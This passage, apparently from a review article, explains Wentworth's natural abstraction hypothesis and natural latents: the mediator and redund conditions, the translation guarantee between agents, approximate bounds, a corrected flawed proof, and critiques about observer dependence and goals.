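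Correlations usually weaken with distance, so the series predicts that a shared concept loses its features one at a time as observers move apart, rather than gradually blurring. The follow-up post *approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out the case of a single shared feature, leaves the result for many features to a later post, and proposes testing the prediction in neural networks. The series treats Gaussian variables as a toy case, since the real world is not even approximately Gaussian. It also takes the correlations as given, and if a thousand features had correlations of 0.9, a summary with a small allowance would need a thousand dimensions.

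### Beyond linear systems

Wentworth meant the linear network as a first step towards the realistic simulation proposed in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He hoped to extend it to at least some chaotic systems by treating small regions as approximately linear, but this failed within months. A chaotic system keeps returning close to earlier states by long, roundabout paths. A view of one small region misses those paths, so it can't show which information chaos will destroy.

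Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade also tried to compute abstractions in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their eight neighbours. Wentworth reported that this "basically did not work", but that an attempt to find more local abstractions in an image-generating neural network worked quite well. Wentworth had not written up either experiment at the time, so the results are hard to assess. The failure on the Game of Life could mean that its summaries are large, or only that the algorithm couldn't find them.

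### Locality, noise and chaos

The physical argument for small summaries doesn't depend on any of these theorems. Influences are local, so information has to pass through many layers to travel far, and noise and chaos should destroy most of it within a moderate distance. Chan, Lang and Jenner attribute this argument to Wentworth. They strongly agree that the universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances, but they think the evidence for such claims comes from intuition and examples, not from the theorems.

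However, a system can lose most of its information and still have a lot left. A gas in a sealed box preserves the same three quantities whether it has a thousand molecules or a trillion trillion. The argument from noise doesn't explain why other systems should behave this way instead of preserving more information as they get larger. Locality isn't enough to ensure it. In the Game of Life, a small pattern called a glider travels across empty space indefinitely, so a stream of gliders can carry a message of any length over any distance. Although the Game of Life has no noise, our world has ways of resisting noise.

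Living things do this on a huge scale. Almost every cell in a human body carries nearly the same three billion letters of DNA, because cells correct most of their copying errors. Someone who knew nothing about human DNA beforehand could learn up to six billion bits about a cell in the ear from a cell in the toe. This is consistent with abstractability, which requires only that the summary be far smaller than the system, since a body has more than 10²⁷ atoms. But a person couldn't hold a six-billion-bit summary in mind as a concept.

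Wentworth also argues that small summaries must be common because science works. Researchers can reproduce each other's experiments by controlling a handful of variables, which would be hopeless if thousands of distant details mattered. This is good evidence about the systems that scientists have learned to handle, but those may be the ones with small summaries. The claim in the slides is only that people can choose chunks of the world whose summaries are low-dimensional, whereas the hypothesis is that most physical systems have such summaries.

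## Would different minds arrive at the same summary?

A minimal sufficient statistic depends on the question, the probability model and the choice of variables, so two minds that differ in any of these may keep different information. Given a year of daily temperatures, someone budgeting for heating may want the average, while a gardener worried about frost wants the minimum. The claim that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries therefore needs a separate argument.

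In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. The agents assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of it, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with quite different latent variables, which are variables in a model that nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever he uses.

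### Mediators and redunds

A natural latent over two observables X₁ and X₂ is a latent variable Λ that is both a mediator and a redund. Λ is a mediator if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. It is a redund if each observable alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two copies of the same newspaper, with unrelated coffee stains. Here are three candidates for the latent variable:

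| Candidate | Mediator? | Redund? |
|---|---|---|
| The headline | No | Yes |
| The whole printed text | Yes | Yes |
| The text and the first copy's stains | Yes | No |

Someone who knows only the headline can still learn about the rest of one copy by reading the other, so the headline is not a mediator. The stains on the first copy are not a redund, because reading the second copy reveals nothing about them. Only the whole text is a natural latent.

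The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redund. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redund, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if it has a single possible value once Λ is known.

Every mediator determines every redund. A natural latent is both, so every mediator determines it and it determines every redund. It is therefore the smallest mediator and the largest redund. Any two natural latents determine each other, so they are the same up to relabelling.

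### The translation guarantee

Suppose Alice's and Bob's latents both mediate between X₁ and X₂. Then Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

One direction follows from the theorem. Alice's natural latent is a redund and Bob's latent is a mediator, so his determines hers. This relies on their agreement on predictions, which ensures that if f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂) under Alice's probabilities, it also does under Bob's.

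For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is a mediator because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He could equally use X₂. A guarantee that covers both choices requires Alice's latent to be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which makes it a redund. Since her latent was already a mediator, it is natural.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. If Bob's latent includes the coffee stains, he can still work out Alice's text from it, but she can't work out the stains from hers. The theorem also doesn't predict that anyone will use a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than a result, that many minds will, because a smallest mediator suits a system with little room to store or pass on information, and a largest redund suits one that can't rely on any single input.

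The assumptions are also strong. Alice and Bob must agree about X₁ and X₂ and divide this part of the world into the same two observables, though they may disagree about the rest of the world.

### Sufficiency in both directions

If an exact natural latent exists between X₁ and X₂, it is the minimal sufficient statistic of X₁ for predicting X₂ and of X₂ for predicting X₁.

The natural latent can be written as f₁(X₁). Because it is a mediator, X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once f₁(X₁) is known, so f₁(X₁) is sufficient. Any other sufficient statistic T(X₁) also makes X₁ and X₂ independent given T(X₁), so it is a mediator and, by the theorem, determines the natural latent. Since every other sufficient statistic determines f₁(X₁), f₁(X₁) is minimal. The same argument with X₁ and X₂ exchanged proves the other half.

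The converse also holds. If the minimal sufficient statistics on the two sides always agree, up to relabelling, they are a single variable. Each side determines this variable, and the two sides are independent given it. An exact natural latent therefore exists only when the best summary of X₁ for predicting X₂ is the same as the best summary of X₂ for predicting X₁.

Different minds often arrive at different summaries. Let X₁ be a fair bit and X₂ a copy that is wrong with probability 0.1. The two values of X₁ give different predictions for X₂, so the minimal sufficient statistic of X₁ for predicting X₂ is X₁ itself. Likewise, the minimal sufficient statistic of X₂ for predicting X₁ is X₂. James and colleagues proved that these summaries keep all the information the two variables share, which here is 0.53 bits, but the summaries still disagree a tenth of the time.

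No exact natural latent exists for these two bits. All four combinations of X₁ and X₂ can occur, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) can always be equal only if both are constant, and a constant cannot mediate between the bits because they are correlated. If Alice uses X₁ as her latent and Bob uses X₂, they agree on every prediction and each latent fully explains the correlation, but neither of them can translate the other's latent without errors.

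*Abstractions as Redundant Information* contains a version of this example with a coin and a written record of how it landed. Suppose someone repeatedly erases either the coin's result or the record, then redraws it at random using its probabilities given the other. If the record is always right, every redraw restores the original result. If the record is wrong 10 per cent of the time, then after a hundred redraws the coin and the record contain almost no information about the original result.

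### Approximate natural latents

With enough noisy copies, a hidden bit can be almost a natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ each consist of nine copies of a hidden fair bit, and each copy is independently wrong with probability 0.1. The hidden bit is a mediator, and either set of nine copies leaves only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty about it.

The theorem has an approximate version that covers such cases. For any latents Λ and Λ′,

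H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ. The first term on the right measures how far Λ falls short of being a mediator, and the other two measure how far Λ′ falls short of being a redund. If all three are small, Λ nearly determines Λ′.

Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, and the median of the first batch is approximately a redund. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, because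 their median is close to a toss-up. The prior probability of such a coin is about 0.06.

If we count this error once for each batch, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the median. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits.

However, the median is far from a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median can hold at most one. Carol could capture more by sorting the estimated bias into ten ranges instead of two, but then more coins would lie near a boundary, where the two batches might give different ranges.

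This trade-off is general. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* shows that, among latents of a fixed entropy that are functions of the observables, those with the most total information about the individual observables have the smallest errors both as mediators and as redunds. Allowing these latents more entropy makes them better mediators but worse redunds. A good approximate natural latent exists only if the smallest mediator is hardly larger than the largest redund.

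### Random latents and a flawed proof

No finite number of flips determines a coin's exact bias. An earlier version of the theory allowed for such latents by requiring only that, once one observable is known, the other adds almost no information about the latent. The bias roughly meets this condition, since a batch of 1,000 flips gives about 4.4 bits of information about it and a second batch adds only half a bit more.

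These random latents give weaker guarantees of translation, so Wentworth and his co-author wanted to show that wherever one exists, a nearly deterministic natural latent exists too. Their proof relied on resampling, or replacing the latent with a fresh random draw based on only one of the observables. They believed they had shown that this could increase the errors only by a limited factor.

Two other researchers found that the proof used an approximation that fails for very small probabilities. They also found counterexamples, including one in which the error grows without limit relative to the original error. Wentworth and his co-author soon estimated a more than 80 per cent chance that a large part of their theory had a fatal flaw. They then proved a narrower result, that imposing the two redundancy conditions one after the other adds no more error than the sum of the errors from imposing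 each separately. A more general version failed numerical tests.

The broader claim may still be true. One partly manual search found no counterexample, and the errors of the deterministic latents it produced were always within a factor of two of the random latents' errors. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* reduces the problem to finding a deterministic latent that has the same mutual information as the random one with each observable and with the pair. The errors would then at most double, but the argument doesn't establish that such a latent always exists. The translation guarantee for nearly deterministic latents holds either way, because the inequality above follows from standard rules of information theory.

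A different limitation appears with three or more observables. Suppose A, B and C are independent bits, and one person sees A and B, another sees B and C, and a third sees C and A. Each pair of people has a natural latent, the bit they both see. But no bit is visible to all three, so there is no natural latent for the whole group. Sam Eisenstat's alternative theory, condensation, handles such cases better because it allows separate latents for different groups of observables.

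### Dividing the world into variables

The guarantee assumes that both minds divide the world into variables in the same way, and a different division can make a natural latent disappear. For example, two particles might always be at the same point, either one metre to the left of a post or one metre to the right. If X₁ and X₂ are their positions, the side they are on is a natural latent worth one bit. But someone could also describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. Because the distance is always zero, these two variables share no information, and the only natural latent is a constant.

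Wentworth replied that the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. Defining variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space would make little sense, and an evolving creature's senses don't mix them that way either. Minds may still describe each patch differently, but relabelling the states of one patch doesn't change mediation or redundancy.

This rules out the most contrived descriptions, but not all the troublesome ones. Physicists often describe a large group of particles by its centre of mass and the position of each particle relative to it, and each of these variables depends on every particle in the group. Many small, overlapping local changes of description can also add up to a global one. Locality is a good reason to expect minds to divide the world in similar ways, but the theorem assumes that they do.

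### Does the scale depend on the observer?

The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas, which anyone can estimate from any sizeable chunk of the gas. The typical error of the estimate is about a third with six molecules and about 0.03 per cent with six million, so temperature is a natural latent between large chunks but not between tiny ones.

Some critics conclude that such concepts depend partly on the observer. In statistical mechanics, the entropy of a gas depends on how physicists group its microscopic states, and the microscopic laws don't determine a single grouping. Every instrument also works at a particular scale. On this view, similar concepts in different AI systems are weak evidence of natural abstractions, because these systems learn from photographs and text that people made, at human scales and about human interests.

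Wentworth regards the summary as a property of the gas. Even an observer who only wants to predict one molecule's later position can do no better than use the energy, the volume and the number of molecules, because chaos erases the other information. But he agreed that observers with different senses could end up with different summaries. In a reply to the critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural*, he argued that capable minds overcome this difference. For example, people can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once people could build instruments to detect them.

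The two positions differ less than they seem to. The gas determines which summary works at a given scale, and temperature works over an enormous range of scales. This supports convergence among minds that can study the same range, which is a weaker claim than convergence among all minds. Similarities between systems trained on the same human data are a poor test of the weaker claim.

### What should a lossy summary leave out?

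Even minds with the same senses may want different things. *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates this with a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, while a second scores for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the middle. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably form concepts of "top half" and "bottom half", and the second concepts of "rim" and "middle". This is a thought experiment, and no players were trained.

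Wentworth answered that an environment contains a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that narrow agents may use only some of them. He argued that a highly capable, general-purpose agent needs nearly all of them, because reasoning without them is either wrong or takes an extreme amount of computation. He accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if such agents, with their different goals, did not converge on the same abstractions.

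The pixel game is not a failure of this kind. Each round starts from a random arrangement, so if the pixels are independent, knowing one part of the grid doesn't help predict another, and there is nothing for a natural latent to summarise. The players' concepts come entirely from the scoring rules. The game shows that minds can have useful concepts that don't correspond to any natural latent, and the translation guarantee doesn't cover those concepts.

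A mind's goals matter more when it can't keep all the relevant information. *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World* presents a formal theory of how agents choose the variables in their causal models and the level of detail. In this theory, the best balance between compression and information depends on how valuable the information is to a particular agent in a particular context. For example, if a forager and a painter could each keep only one bit of information about a mushroom, the forager would keep the bit about whether it is poisonous and the painter would keep one about its exact shade of brown.

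One reply is that some information is useful for far more purposes than the rest. Biologists can use a DNA sequence for many purposes, but a hash of it, a short scrambled code, is useful mainly for checking whether two copies match. An agent that doesn't yet know what its goals will be also has reason to keep the most widely useful information. This explains why the summaries made by minds with different goals would still overlap a good deal. But two biologists who study different diseases, and can each store only a tenth of the sequence, have good reason to keep different genes.
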